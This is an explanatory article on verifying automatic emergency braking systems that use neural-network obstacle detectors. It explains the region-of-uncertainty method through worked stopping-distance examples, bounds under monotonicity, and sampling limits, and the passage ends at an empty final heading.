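# Regions of uncertainty in automatic emergency braking: where a learned detector's errors decide safety

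## What does automatic emergency braking do, and where does machine learning enter?

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes without the driver's input when a collision ahead is imminent. It stops the car short of the obstacle or, if there is too little room, reduces the speed of the impact. The European Union has required it on new car models since 2022.

In many of these systems, a neural network detects obstacles. Engineers train the network on labelled images instead of writing its rules by hand, and it will misclassify some new images. Most of these errors are harmless, but a few lead to a crash. It is hard to tell from the images which errors are dangerous, because the outcome depends largely on how fast the car was going and how much room it had left to brake when the error occurred.

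### From the camera to the brakes and back

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) describes a simple AEB system. A camera photographs the road ahead, and a detector, which is a neural network that classifies images, labels each picture as showing a vehicle or not. Radar measures the distance to the obstacle, but only up to 30 metres. The controller, which is ordinary software, uses the label, the distance and the speeds of the two vehicles to decide whether to brake and how hard. The brakes slow the car, and the camera takes its next picture from the car's new position.

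Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop because each output changes the next input, so an error can affect later inputs too. If the detector misses a car in one image, the controller does not brake, and the next image is taken closer to the car than it would otherwise have been.

Only the detector in this loop uses machine learning. The controller follows rules that an engineer can read, and mechanics describes the vehicle's motion well enough. This design also limits the detector's role. Radar supplies the distance within 30 metres. Beyond that, the system relies on the camera alone, and a detection puts it into a warning state.

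The controller has four modes. It stays in safe mode as long as nothing ahead calls for braking. Once something does, it switches to warning mode, which leaves the braking to the driver at first. If the driver fails to act, the controller switches to braking mode and slows the car itself. If the controller calculates that a crash is unavoidable, it enters collision mitigation mode and brakes fully to limit the damage.

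The controller chooses between modes using a measure of urgency, usually time to collision, which is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle 60 metres away has a time to collision of four seconds.

Time to collision is easy to compute, but it does not settle whether the car can stop. For that one needs the stopping distance. Write v for the speed, t for the delay before the brakes take hold and a for the deceleration once they do. During the delay the car covers vt at full speed. It then needs v/a seconds to come to rest, at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/2a. The total is

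stopping distance = vt + v²/2a.

With a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 9 m/s², about what a good dry road allows, a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 3 + 12.5 = 15.5 metres to stop. At 30 metres per second it needs 6 + 50 = 56 metres, because the second term, the braking distance, grows with the square of the speed. Time to collision alone therefore doesn't determine whether a car can stop. With 1.5 seconds left, a car at 10 metres per second is 15 metres from the obstacle and can stop in about half that distance. A car at 30 metres per second is 45 metres away and will hit it.

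Road grip has a similar effect. *AEBS Algorithm with Tire-Road Friction Coefficient Estimation* (2013) points out that a typical system triggers on time to collision, which depends only on the gap and the relative speed and so ignores how slippery the road is. One remedy is to include stopping distance in the trigger, as Lee, Kim and colleagues proposed in *Development of FCW And AEB Algorithms using Vehicle Stopping Distance* (2014).

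The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a consultation draft, reproduces United Nations Regulation 152, the international rule for AEB in passenger cars and light vans. The rule defines emergency braking as a braking demand of at least 5 m/s². At closing speeds too high for the system to avoid the collision, the driver must normally get a warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking starts. At 15 metres per second, a car braking at 5 m/s² with the same 0.2-second delay needs 25.5 metres to stop, and it travels another 12 metres during a 0.8-second warning. The system would have to detect the obstacle at 37.5 metres, but the radar in the model above reaches only 30 metres, so a designer might want a camera that reaches further.

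The regulation allows some collisions. An unloaded passenger car must avoid hitting a stationary car at test speeds up to 42 km/h, but at a test speed of 60 km/h it may still hit the car at 35 km/h. These limits apply only on a flat, dry road in decent light, without dense fog or heavy rain, and when the target vehicle has an ordinary shape and stands clear of other objects. Many of the conditions that make detection difficult are therefore excluded, although the manufacturer must still show that the system does not switch off or change its strategy unreasonably when conditions get worse.

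### Misses, false alarms and the trouble with accuracy

A detector that answers yes or no can make two kinds of error. It can miss an obstacle that is there, or raise a false alarm when the road is clear. The usual measure of quality is the error rate, which is the total number of misses and false alarms divided by the number of pictures in the test. Accuracy is one minus the error rate.

False alarms can also be dangerous, because a car that brakes hard for a shadow may surprise the driver behind. The UN regulation requires manufacturers to design against braking where no collision threatens. According to its introduction, drivers who experience enough false braking will also switch the system off. But misses lead to collisions more directly, and two cases with a miss are enough to show why accuracy is a poor guide to safety.

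Suppose a car relies on its camera alone, takes 20 pictures a second and travels at 15 metres per second towards a stationary vehicle. In the first case, the vehicle is 60 metres away and the detector misses it in a single frame. The car travels 0.75 metres before the next picture, in which the detector finds the vehicle. The car has 59.25 metres left and needs 15.5 to stop, so the miss has no effect that a passenger would notice.

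In the second case the vehicle is 25 metres away and the detector misses it for a full second. The car covers 15 metres in that time, which leaves 10. It travels another 3 metres before the brakes take hold, brakes over the remaining 7, and hits the vehicle at about 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h. If the detector had worked, the car would have stopped with 9.5 metres to spare.

One miss in 1,000 frames is an error rate of 0.1 per cent. The second case contains 20 misses, and if they are the only errors in 20,000 frames, or about 17 minutes of driving, the error rate is also 0.1 per cent. A detector that misses every tenth frame has an error rate of 10 per cent, a hundred times higher. But in the second case, if the controller keeps braking through a single missed frame, that detector would delay braking by at most one frame, and the car would stop with nearly 9 metres to spare.

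The rest of the system matters as much as the timing. If the car in the second case had a radar that works within 30 metres and a controller that acts on its readings, as in the model of Dreossi and colleagues, the camera's one-second failure to detect would not necessarily cause a collision.

### Specifications and robustness values

If accuracy is the wrong measure, engineers need another, and in this field they use the specification, a precise statement of what a system must do. *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan) distinguishes specifications for a whole system (the cruise control must not damage the car) from specifications for one module (if the input lies between −2 and 2, the output must lie between −1 and 1).

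A specification for the detector alone is hard to write because it would have to define which arrays of pixels count as a picture of a car. Dreossi and colleagues note that there is no agreed formal definition of a correct learned component. A specification for the whole braking system avoids this problem because it can be written in terms of distances instead of pixels.

The language they used is signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. Its main operators are "always", "eventually" and "until". For AEB a single short formula will do:

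G (distance > 0)

The G stands for "globally" and means always. The formula means that the distance between the car and the obstacle is greater than zero at every moment of the run, so the car never touches it.

A run either satisfies this formula or violates it, so a car that stops 10 metres short and a car that stops 10 centimetres short both pass. To distinguish such runs, signal temporal logic also defines a numerical robustness value, which measures how far a run is from violating the specification. For an "always" formula, this value is the smallest margin at any moment in the run.

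Suppose a run records distances of 40, 12 and then 3 metres. The margins above zero are the distances themselves, so the robustness value is the smallest of them, 3. In a second run the distances are 40, 12 and −2, which is possible in a simulator that lets the car's position run on past the obstacle's. The robustness value is then −2, and the minus sign means that the run broke the specification. If the formula required more than 5 metres at all times, the first run would also fail, because its margins would be 35, 7 and −2.

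*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes this minimum-and-maximum calculation as the version most commonly used in testing and monitoring, and adds that a value of exactly zero is inconclusive. Unlike an error rate, which averages over all the pictures, the robustness value of an "always" formula comes from the single worst moment.

A car that brakes for every shadow satisfies the formula above, and so does a car that never moves, because a specification covers only the requirements written into it. Limiting false alarms requires a further formula.

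### Searching for a crash

Falsification is the search for an input that makes a system break its specification. Such an input is called a counterexample. For AEB, the input includes the car's starting speed, its starting distance from the obstacle and the camera images. A typical search program picks an input, simulates the run and calculates the robustness value. If the value is positive, the program tries another input, usually with changes like those that have lowered the value. It stops when the value falls below zero or when it reaches its limit on simulations.

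A negative value shows that the simulated car crashes in at least one situation. If the search uses up its budget without finding a negative value, Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan call the result inconclusive, because the search covered only some inputs and a counterexample may lie among the others.

This is a practical worry as well as a logical one. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, compared current falsification programs on a set of standard problems. In one of the simplest, a simulated car with an automatic transmission must stay below a speed of 120 for the first 20 seconds. Each program had ten tries of up to 1,500 simulations. Random sampling and three of the purpose-built tools never found a violation, while FalCAuN found one in every try, after an average of 448 simulations. A tester who relied on random sampling could have run 15,000 simulations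 without a failure and wrongly concluded that the car met its specification.

Verification, by contrast, means proving that no counterexample exists. This is possible for some systems, but whether a system that mixes software with continuous motion can ever reach a dangerous state is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly in every case. Proof becomes even harder when the system includes a large neural network, and perhaps parts whose inner workings the manufacturer does not disclose. Dreossi and colleagues say that one cannot expect to prove such systems correct, and they look for failures instead.

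Even that search is enormous if taken literally. Their example is a camera that produces colour pictures of 1000 × 600 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a picture consists of 1,800,000 numbers, each of which can take 256 values. There are therefore 256^1,800,000 possible pictures, a number with more than 4.3 million digits. For ten seconds of driving at 20 pictures a second, the exponent is 200 times larger.

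Almost all of these pictures are coloured static that no camera on a road would record, so sampling them at random is useless. The robustness value is little help either, because changing a few pixels seldom changes the detector's answer, and if the answer stays the same, the car brakes as before and the value does not change.

The starting speed and starting distance, by contrast, are only two numbers, so a program can explore them thoroughly. At some combinations the car stops in time even if the detector fails, and at others it crashes even if the detector is perfect, because there is not enough road. A search for detector errors that cause crashes can leave out images from both kinds of situation. The first step, before examining any images, is therefore to find the speeds and distances at which the detector's output determines whether the car crashes.

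## How is the region of uncertainty defined and calculated?

Dreossi and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, developed a method for finding these speeds and distances. They presented it at a NASA symposium on formal methods in May 2017 and published an extended version in the *Journal of Automated Reasoning* in 2019. The method replaces the neural network in the simulation with a much simpler detector. It simulates each situation twice, once with a detector that is never wrong and once with a detector that is always wrong. If the car stops in the first run and crashes in the second, the outcome depends on the detector's output, and the situation belongs to the region of uncertainty.

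Seshia set out the general idea in a November 2017 technical report, *Compositional Verification without Compositional Specification for Learning-Based Systems*. Engineers usually verify a large system by writing a specification for each component, showing that each component meets its specification, and then showing that the specifications together guarantee what the whole system must do. This doesn't work if a component has no specification, as is usually the case for a neural network that recognises cars. The definitions below follow *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018), which bases its account of the method mainly on Seshia's report.

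### Why the requirement covers the whole car

"The detector finds every car" is hard to make into a precise specification. It is unclear whether a picture contains a car if a lorry hides all but one headlight, if the car is on a billboard, or if it is so far away that it fills four pixels. Seshia (2021) asked, "How do you specify 'a car'?" in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*.

Developers use labelled pictures instead of a definition. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues note in *Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* that perception networks typically learn from such data without any formal or even informal requirements. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery.) Each label gives the right answer for only one picture, so even fifty thousand labels don't specify the right answer for a new picture from the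 camera.

*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, surveys requirements on a network alone that can be made precise. One is robustness, which requires the network to give the same answer for two pictures that differ by less than some small amount. Another requires the answer to stay the same when the car in the picture moves or changes size. Both are useful, but they only require consistent answers, so a detector that answers "no car" to every picture satisfies them. A braking system also needs the answers to be right at certain moments.

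Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, proposed to change the problem. They thought it might be unnecessary to specify the learned component at all, provided that engineers specify the system around it. Their example is a vehicle that must keep a minimum distance from every object while it is moving. Seshia and colleagues write this requirement in signal temporal logic as

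G (moving ⇒ distance > Δ)

where Δ is the chosen margin and the arrow means "implies". The condition "moving" matters, because without it a parked car would violate the specification whenever another driver pulled up close behind.

Engineers can check a requirement like this only on a complete car, with its brakes, its controller and a road to drive on. The result does not apply to other vehicles, so a network that is good enough for a small car may not be good enough for a van that takes longer to stop. The method also does not produce the missing specification for the network. Seshia and colleagues describe the constraints it produces as guidance on where to look for counterexamples. A network may misread many of the pictures these constraints point to without causing a crash.

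### Two simpler detectors

An environment here means everything in a run apart from the detector and the controller. It includes the car's starting speed, its distance from the obstacle and whatever the camera can photograph. Three sets of environments are needed:

- The safe set, U, contains the environments in which the system meets its specification with its real detector. The original papers call it the validity domain.
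- The optimistic safe set, U⁺, contains those in which the system meets the specification with a perfect detector.
- The pessimistic safe set, U⁻, contains those in which it meets the specification with a detector that is always wrong.

The region of uncertainty is what remains of U⁺ after U⁻ is taken away:

region of uncertainty = U⁺ minus U⁻

*Principles for Verified Learning-Based CPS* (Seshia, 2017) describes the region of uncertainty less formally, as the region where the learned component's output "matters". The definition is most useful if U contains U⁻ and lies within U⁺. One would expect this, but it does not hold for some controllers.

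U is hard to calculate because it depends on how the network responds to an enormous number of images. U⁺ and U⁻ are much easier to calculate because the two simple detectors don't use images. The simulator can supply the right or wrong answer directly from the obstacle's known position. For a stationary obstacle on a given road, the only remaining variables are the starting speed and starting distance.

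A program can then run both analyses at each point on a grid of speeds and distances. Speeds from 0 to 40 m/s in steps of 1 m/s and distances from 0 to 120 metres in steps of 1 metre give 41 × 121 = 4,961 combinations, so the two analyses take 9,922 runs in total. The result is approximate because the true border usually falls between grid points. Dreossi and colleagues used this general kind of sampling. They add that the same scheme could prove a system safe if a program could prove the results of both analyses and another method could cover the region between them.

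The two analyses divide the speeds and distances into three zones:

- Outside U⁺, the car crashes even with a perfect detector, so retraining the network cannot help. The engineer has to change the controller, fit better brakes or a longer-range sensor, or limit the speed.
- In the region of uncertainty, the engineer should study the detector.
- Inside U⁻, the car stops even if the detector is always wrong, and the engineer can leave the detector alone as far as this specification is concerned.

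Without this division, it is easy to work on the wrong part of the system. Suppose a simulated car hits an obstacle, and the log shows that the network missed it in thirty successive frames. If the run began outside U⁺, retraining the network on similar pictures will not prevent the crash, even though that is the natural response.

### A worked example with radar and a camera

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A car approaches a stationary obstacle at constant speed. Its radar reaches 30 metres and never fails, and its camera reaches 120 metres. Half a second passes between the first report of the obstacle and the moment the brakes take hold, after which the car slows at 8 m/s². The specification is that the distance stays above zero. At a speed of v metres per second,

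stopping distance = 0.5v + v²/16.

In the optimistic analysis, the camera reports the obstacle as soon as it is within 120 metres. At any speed up to 40 m/s (144 km/h), the car then stops in time whenever the starting distance is greater than the stopping distance. At 40 m/s the stopping distance reaches 120 metres, so above that speed even a perfect camera reports the obstacle too late.

The pessimistic analysis assumes that the camera detects nothing and the radar detects the obstacle at 30 metres, or immediately if the obstacle starts closer. From 30 metres, the car can stop in time only if its stopping distance, 0.5v + v²/16, is less than 30 metres. Setting the two equal gives v² + 8v − 480 = 0, and the positive solution is v = 18.3 m/s, or about 66 km/h.

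Below 18.3 m/s the region of uncertainty is therefore empty. At 15 m/s, for example, the car needs 21.6 metres to stop, so it hits an obstacle that first appears at 20 metres and stops for one that first appears at 25. The camera does not affect either outcome because the radar covers both distances.

At 25 m/s (90 km/h), the car needs 51.6 metres to stop. If an obstacle first appears at 80 metres, the car can stop in time only if the camera detects it, because the radar doesn't detect it until 30 metres. The same is true of every starting distance beyond 51.6 metres, so all of them are in the region of uncertainty. If the obstacle first appears at 45 metres, the car can't stop in time even with a perfect camera.

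The camera still makes the collision less severe in that last case. If it reports the obstacle at 45 metres, the car covers 12.5 metres before the brakes take effect, brakes over the remaining 32.5, and hits the obstacle at about 10 m/s, or 37 km/h. With the radar alone it hits at 67 km/h. Both runs fail the specification, so the point lies outside the region. If the specification instead required any impact to be slower than 40 km/h, the point would lie inside it, because whether the car passed would depend on the camera. A region of uncertainty is always defined relative to a particular specification, and an engineer who ignores the detector outside that region may miss a large reduction in harm.

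A stricter specification moves the borders in a similar way. If the car must always stay more than 2 metres from the obstacle, it has only 28 metres to stop after the radar's report. It therefore begins to depend on the camera at 17.5 m/s instead of 18.3 m/s.

### The same car on a wet road

If rain halves the deceleration to 4 m/s², the stopping distance becomes 0.5v + v²/8, and the highest speed at which the radar alone is enough falls to 13.6 m/s, or about 49 km/h. At 25 m/s the car needs 90.6 metres to stop. The table gives the starting distances that fall in the region at five speeds.

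| Speed | Stopping distance, dry | In the region, dry | Stopping distance, wet | In the region, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 11.3 m | none | 17.5 m | none |
| 15 m/s | 21.6 m | none | 35.6 m | beyond 35.6 m |
| 20 m/s | 35.0 m | beyond 35.0 m | 60.0 m | beyond 60.0 m |
| 25 m/s | 51.6 m | beyond 51.6 m | 90.6 m | beyond 90.6 m |
| 30 m/s | 71.3 m | beyond 71.3 m | 127.5 m | none |

Rain moves some situations into the region and others out of it. At 15 m/s and 50 metres, the car can avoid a crash without its camera on a dry road but needs it on a wet one. At 25 m/s and 70 metres, whether the car crashes on a dry road depends on what the camera detects, but on a wet road it crashes regardless. At 30 m/s on a wet road, the region is empty because the stopping distance exceeds the camera's range, which is a different reason than at 10 m/s. No improvement to the detector will help there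 unless the car also slows down or gets a longer-range camera.

Even with the same detector, stopping distance depends on how slippery the road is. If the engineer does not know this in advance, the analysis must either include deceleration as a third variable, alongside speed and distance, or use probabilities. *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty* (2026) takes the second approach, running many randomised simulations to estimate the probability that the stopping distance exceeds the initial gap. This makes the sharp border of U⁺ gradual. The paper leaves sensor dropout and hidden obstacles to future work, so it does not yet provide the pessimistic half of the calculation.

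### One speed and distance, many pictures

The point "25 m/s, 80 metres" on a dry road covers many situations. The obstacle might be a white van at noon or a black hatchback at dusk, in the middle of the lane or partly on the verge, against open sky or parked cars. These differences don't affect U⁺ or U⁻, because the two simple detectors don't use the image. Each point is therefore entirely inside or entirely outside each set.

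The real safe set depends on light, position and background as well as speed and distance, so its border cannot be drawn on a chart of speed against distance alone. At 80 metres the network may find the van in time but miss the hatchback until too late, so the same point on the chart can be safe with one picture and unsafe with another. In simulation, Dreossi and colleagues found that moving the obstacle sideways in the picture, at the same speed and distance, was enough to turn a collision into a safe stop.

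If an engineer tests 1,000 pictures at this point and the car crashes with 12 of them, the crash rate for those pictures is 1.2 per cent. This is an estimate for the road only if the pictures appear in the sample about as often as they do in traffic, which won't be true of a set chosen to be difficult.

### The deadline for detection

The region of uncertainty describes only how a run starts, so identifying which misses during the run are dangerous also requires a deadline for detection. On the dry road at 25 m/s, the car must detect the obstacle before the distance to it falls to 51.6 metres.

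Suppose the obstacle first appears at 100 metres, well inside the region. If the camera misses it until 55 metres, the car still stops with 3.4 metres to spare, so the misses are harmless. If the camera first detects it at 50 metres, the car hits it at 5 m/s (18 km/h). The pessimistic analysis assumes a detector that is always wrong and so never detects the obstacle in time, but a real detector may make many errors and still detect it in time.

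At 30 frames per second, the car travels 0.83 metres between frames. It takes 1.94 seconds to travel from 100 metres to the deadline, so the detector has about 58 frames in which to find the obstacle. If the obstacle first appears at 60 metres, the detector has only about 10 frames. On the wet road, where the deadline is at 90.6 metres, it has about 11 frames to find an obstacle that appears at 100 metres.

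One detection is enough only if the controller acts on it. To reduce false alarms, a designer might make the controller wait for five detections in a row. The first detection then has to come four frames earlier, which moves the deadline to about 55 metres.

If a detector misses one frame in ten and its misses are independent, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.1 multiplied by itself ten times, or one in 10 billion. Independent means that a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next no more likely. But successive frames are too alike for the misses to be independent. When the obstacle is 80 metres away, its image grows by only about 1 per cent from one frame to the next, and the light and the background hardly change, so whatever caused a miss in one frame will probably still be present in the next. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) makes the same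 point about robots, noting that an unsafe area that is hard to detect at one moment is likely to be hard to detect at the next.

Suppose the detector misses one obstacle in every hundred in every frame, perhaps because it is an unusual shape, and misses each of the other ninety-nine in 9.1 per cent of frames, independently. The overall miss rate is still 10 per cent, but the chance of missing an obstacle ten times in a row is now about one in 100. That is 100 million times higher than the result of multiplying the overall miss rate by itself for ten frames. Starting from 100 metres, with 58 frames, does not help, because the detector will miss that one obstacle in all of them.

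The engineer has to measure the fraction of approaches to obstacles in which the detector misses the obstacle in every frame before the deadline. A miss rate calculated over individual frames hides these failures. If the detector meets the deadline in all of 300 approaches, each to a different obstacle chosen at random from those the car will encounter, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than one approach in 100. Three hundred frames from a single approach would provide very little evidence about that rate.

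## Do the two extreme analyses bracket the real system, and what about false alarms?

An engineer who follows this method doesn't try to improve the detector for situations where the car would stop even if the detector were always wrong. That makes sense only if no real detector can do worse than one that is always wrong. With some controllers, a detector that is occasionally right causes a crash that an always-wrong detector would not.

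In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi and colleagues write that U⁺ is "expected" to contain U⁻, but they give no condition under which it does.

### The missing condition

The monotonicity condition is that more detector error must never make the system safer. When a car approaches a stationary obstacle that stays in the camera's view, the right output is "obstacle" in every frame, so the only possible error is a miss. Over a run, the detector produces a sequence such as detection, miss, miss, detection. If sequence B contains every miss in sequence A, and possibly others, the condition requires that if the car stops in time with B, it also stops in time with A.

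If the condition holds, U⁻ lies inside U, and U lies inside U⁺. In any environment in U⁻, the car stops even though the detector misses the obstacle in every frame. The real detector misses it in some or all of those frames, so by the condition the car stops with the real detector too, and the environment is in U. In any environment in U, the car stops with the real detector. The perfect detector has no misses, so by the same condition the car also stops with it, and the environment is in U⁺.

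Whether the condition holds depends on the controller and the vehicle, and an engineer can examine both without looking at any images. It holds for a simple controller that brakes whenever the camera or the radar reports an obstacle, because an extra detection can only make the car slow down sooner. It may fail when the controller has memory, such as a timer or a mode that one detection can switch on.

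### Bounds that hold for any controller

There is a way to bracket the real system without the condition. Instead of two particular detectors, consider every sequence of outputs that any detector could produce, and define two new sets:

- U_all contains the environments in which the car meets its specification under every possible output sequence.
- U_some contains those in which it does so under at least one.

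An environment fixes everything outside the detector and the controller, including the scene the camera photographs, so the real detector produces one particular sequence in it. If the environment is in U_all, the car is safe under every sequence, including that one, so the environment is also in U. If it is in U, the car is safe under at least that one sequence, so the environment is also in U_some. Therefore U_all lies inside U, and U lies inside U_some, whatever the controller does.

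The same argument applies to the perfect detector and the always-wrong one, since each also produces one of the possible sequences. So U_all lies inside U⁻, and U⁺ lies inside U_some. The region between U⁺ and U⁻ can therefore leave out part of the region between U_some and U_all, but it never extends beyond it. When the monotonicity condition holds and misses are the only possible errors, the two regions are identical, and two runs per starting point are enough to find them.

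Without the condition, the calculation takes far longer. A car that starts 100 metres from an obstacle at 25 m/s has about 58 frames before its deadline for detection. With two possible outputs in each frame, there are 2^58, or about 290 quadrillion, sequences for a single starting point. Simulating them all at a million runs a second would take about 9,000 years.

Working backwards takes much less computation. A program first marks every state in which the car has hit the obstacle. It then marks every state from which either output leads to a marked state in the next frame, and repeats this until there is nothing left to mark. The unmarked states make up U_all. To find U_some, the program marks a state only if both outputs lead to marked states.

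The amount of computation now depends on how much information the controller stores. The earlier grid of speeds and distances has 4,961 points. A one-second timer in the controller, at 30 frames a second, has 31 possible values and raises the number of states to 153,791, which is still easy to compute. But if the brakes respond half a second late, the state must also include the last 15 commands, which the brakes have yet to carry out. Those commands have 32,768 possible combinations, which brings the total to about 5 billion states. A program would also have to round each new speed and distance to the grid, and to keep the bound valid it would have to follow every grid point that rounding might otherwise leave out.

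In *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath (2024) present a case study on autonomous aircraft in which they replace a neural network with a worst-case description of this general kind. They use it to derive requirements on the network's outputs that guarantee the safety of the whole system. Allowing any output at all is very cautious, and evidence about a detector's real error rates can justify tighter bounds.

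### A detector that does worse than always wrong

The car in the earlier worked example is on a dry road, with a 30-metre radar and a half-second delay before the brakes take hold. At 18 m/s it travels 9 metres during the delay and 20.25 metres while braking, so it needs 29.25 metres to stop. If the camera always misses the obstacle, the radar detects it at 30 metres and the car stops with 0.75 metres to spare. If the camera is perfect, the car stops much earlier. The car stops safely in both extreme analyses, so this point lies outside the region of uncertainty.

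Now suppose the designer has added a lockout to prevent jerky braking. Whenever the brakes release because an obstacle has disappeared, the controller does not brake again for one second. The lockout is meant for false alarms. It makes no difference in either extreme analysis because it takes effect only when the detector finds the obstacle and then loses it, which neither the perfect detector nor the always-wrong detector does.

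A flickering detector does trigger it. Suppose the camera detects the obstacle for a tenth of a second at about 41 metres and then loses it. Half a second later the brakes act for a tenth of a second, slowing the car to 17.2 m/s, and release just as it reaches 30 metres. The radar now detects the obstacle, but the lockout has begun. The car covers 17.2 metres in the next second, leaving 12.8. Even if the brakes then take hold at once, the car needs 17.2²/16 = 18.5 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 9.5 m/s, or 34 km/h.

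The flickering detector made fewer errors than the one that missed every frame, but it still caused a crash. The environment is in U⁻ but not in U. The same flicker causes a collision at any speed between about 16.1 and 18.3 m/s, a range where the camera doesn't matter according to the two extreme analyses. A flicker at a different moment could be worse.

The example is constructed, and a sensible designer would let the radar override the lockout. With that change, a camera detection before 30 metres can only reduce the car's speed at 30 metres, so the condition holds again. But an engineer would first have to know about the problem, and neither of the two standard runs would reveal it. One easy precaution is to add a few runs with detectors that switch on and off at moments likely to cause trouble. If any of these runs ends in a crash inside U⁻, the condition has failed.

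Another option is to leave out the pessimistic analysis. Dreossi and colleagues note in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* that their method also works without this analysis, with the whole of U⁺ as the region of uncertainty. The search then has a larger region to cover, but it no longer excludes places like the one above.

### When a false alarm prevents a crash

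The other half of the bracket can fail too. Suppose a car approaches a bend at 25 m/s, and a stationary vehicle beyond the bend comes into view 45 metres ahead. With a perfect detector the car crashes, because it needs 51.6 metres to stop. A worse detector mistakes a shadow before the bend for an obstacle, so the car brakes for a quarter of a second. It then comes round the bend at 23 m/s and stops in 44.6 metres, with about 0.4 metres to spare. This environment is in U but not in U⁺.

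A scenario that is unsafe with a perfect detector can even be in U⁻, the set of scenarios that are safe with the pessimistic detector. Dreossi and colleagues define the pessimistic detector as one that misclassifies every picture, so it reports an obstacle when the road is clear. If the controller acts on that report, the car stops before it reaches the bend and never hits anything. This contradicts the expectation that U⁺ contains U⁻.

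This matters less in practice than the flicker. U⁺ is meant to show where a better detector could help, and no one would try to improve a detector by training it to trigger braking for shadows. Likewise, U_some is not very useful on a clear road, because a car that brakes early enough, even for no reason, avoids almost every collision ahead.

The example shows that a single pessimistic analysis should not cover both misses and false alarms. When the specification only requires the car not to hit the obstacle ahead, the pessimistic detector should miss every obstacle and raise no false alarms. False alarms need their own analysis and specification.

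### Safe sets estimated from samples

A program estimates the safe sets from simulations, and the estimates are not guaranteed bounds, although the argument so far has treated them as exact. Each simulation tests only one combination of starting distance and speed, such as 30 metres and 18 m/s. If the simulated starting distances are a metre apart, an unsafe patch half a metre wide can lie between two of them and go undetected.

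Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues (2021), in *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, found simple braking systems in which monotonic safety fails. Monotonic safety is the assumption that if a car stops from 30 metres, it will also stop from 31, or from 30 at a slightly lower speed. Most engineers would use this assumption to fill the gaps. It concerns the car's speed and distance, not the number of detector errors, so it is a separate condition from the one above.

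In one of their examples, a car travels at 11 m/s and its detector checks for the obstacle once a second. Each detection reduces the car's speed by 10 m/s. The chance of detection is 100 per cent at the obstacle and falls steadily to zero at 20 metres. The car avoids a collision with probability 0.296 if it starts 14 metres away and 0.315 if it starts 13 metres away. The closer start is safer because the car cannot avoid a collision if the detector misses at the first check, and the chance of detection at that check is 35 per cent at 13 metres but only 30 per cent at 14.

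In another example, a higher speed is safer. The detector finds the obstacle half the time at any distance, and the controller brakes at 3 m/s² until the car is within 11 metres of the obstacle and at 10 m/s² after that. Starting 20 metres away, a car travelling at 9 m/s has a 0.5 probability of avoiding the collision, compared with 0.34 at 8 m/s. After one second, only the faster car is close enough for hard braking.

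Cleaveland and colleagues checked how often this happens in a less artificial system, a very small model of emergency braking in which the car starts 9 metres from the obstacle at 1.2 m/s. They had divided speeds and distances into intervals, which leaves it unclear which interval the car enters next. Even this small model had 11,664 ways of settling those choices. The assumption held under all of them for 15 of the 17 pairs of states they tested. For the other two pairs, it held under only 50 and 66 per cent of them, most likely because those states lay near a point where the controller changes its braking. Relying on the assumption raised the lowest estimated probability of safety from 0.986 to 0.990, which is a small error but in the dangerous direction.

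A grid should therefore be finest near the controller's thresholds, such as the edge of the radar's range and the points where the braking mode changes. Most runs on a uniform grid fall where common sense is enough to predict the result.

Estimating U itself is harder, because the real detector's output varies with the picture and one run per grid point is not enough. In the CARLA driving simulator, the same group ran 300 approaches from 160 metres at 20 m/s with a real neural network, and the car crashed in 20. For that one combination of speed and distance, the true crash rate is between 4 and 10 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Repeating this at all 4,961 grid points would take almost 1.5 million simulations.

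The bounds can include some of this error. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides the distances to the obstacle into intervals and estimates the chance of detection in each. It replaces each estimate with a confidence interval to account for the limited number of pictures, then widens the confidence interval because the chance of detection varies within each distance interval. With 20 distance intervals, 95 per cent confidence in the overall result requires 99.75 per cent confidence for each.

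In a test with an artificial detector whose true behaviour was known, the calculated range for the probability of safety contained the simulated value at every interval width tried. Without the widening, it did so only when the intervals were very narrow. The guarantee assumes that the widening is at least as large as the real change within each interval. That change is estimated from a smooth curve fitted to the data, so a detector with a sudden blind spot at one distance could violate that assumption.

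An error in the vehicle model puts the border in the wrong place, and running more simulations on a finer grid does not correct it. In the example at 18 m/s, the car stops on radar alone with 0.75 metres to spare. If the real brakes slow the car at 7 m/s² instead of 8, it needs 32.1 metres to stop and crashes. If they reach 8 m/s² but take 0.6 seconds to respond instead of 0.5, it needs 31.1 metres and also crashes.

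An engineer can allow for this by using cautious values in the pessimistic analysis and favourable ones in the optimistic analysis. Suppose the real deceleration on a dry road is between 7 and 9 m/s². The pessimistic analysis then uses 7 m/s², and the radar alone is enough only up to 17.3 m/s instead of 18.3. The optimistic analysis uses 9 m/s², and a car at 25 m/s can stop from 47.2 metres instead of 51.6. The region of uncertainty grows at both borders and now includes situations where the doubt is about the brakes rather than the detector.

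### A separate region for false alarms

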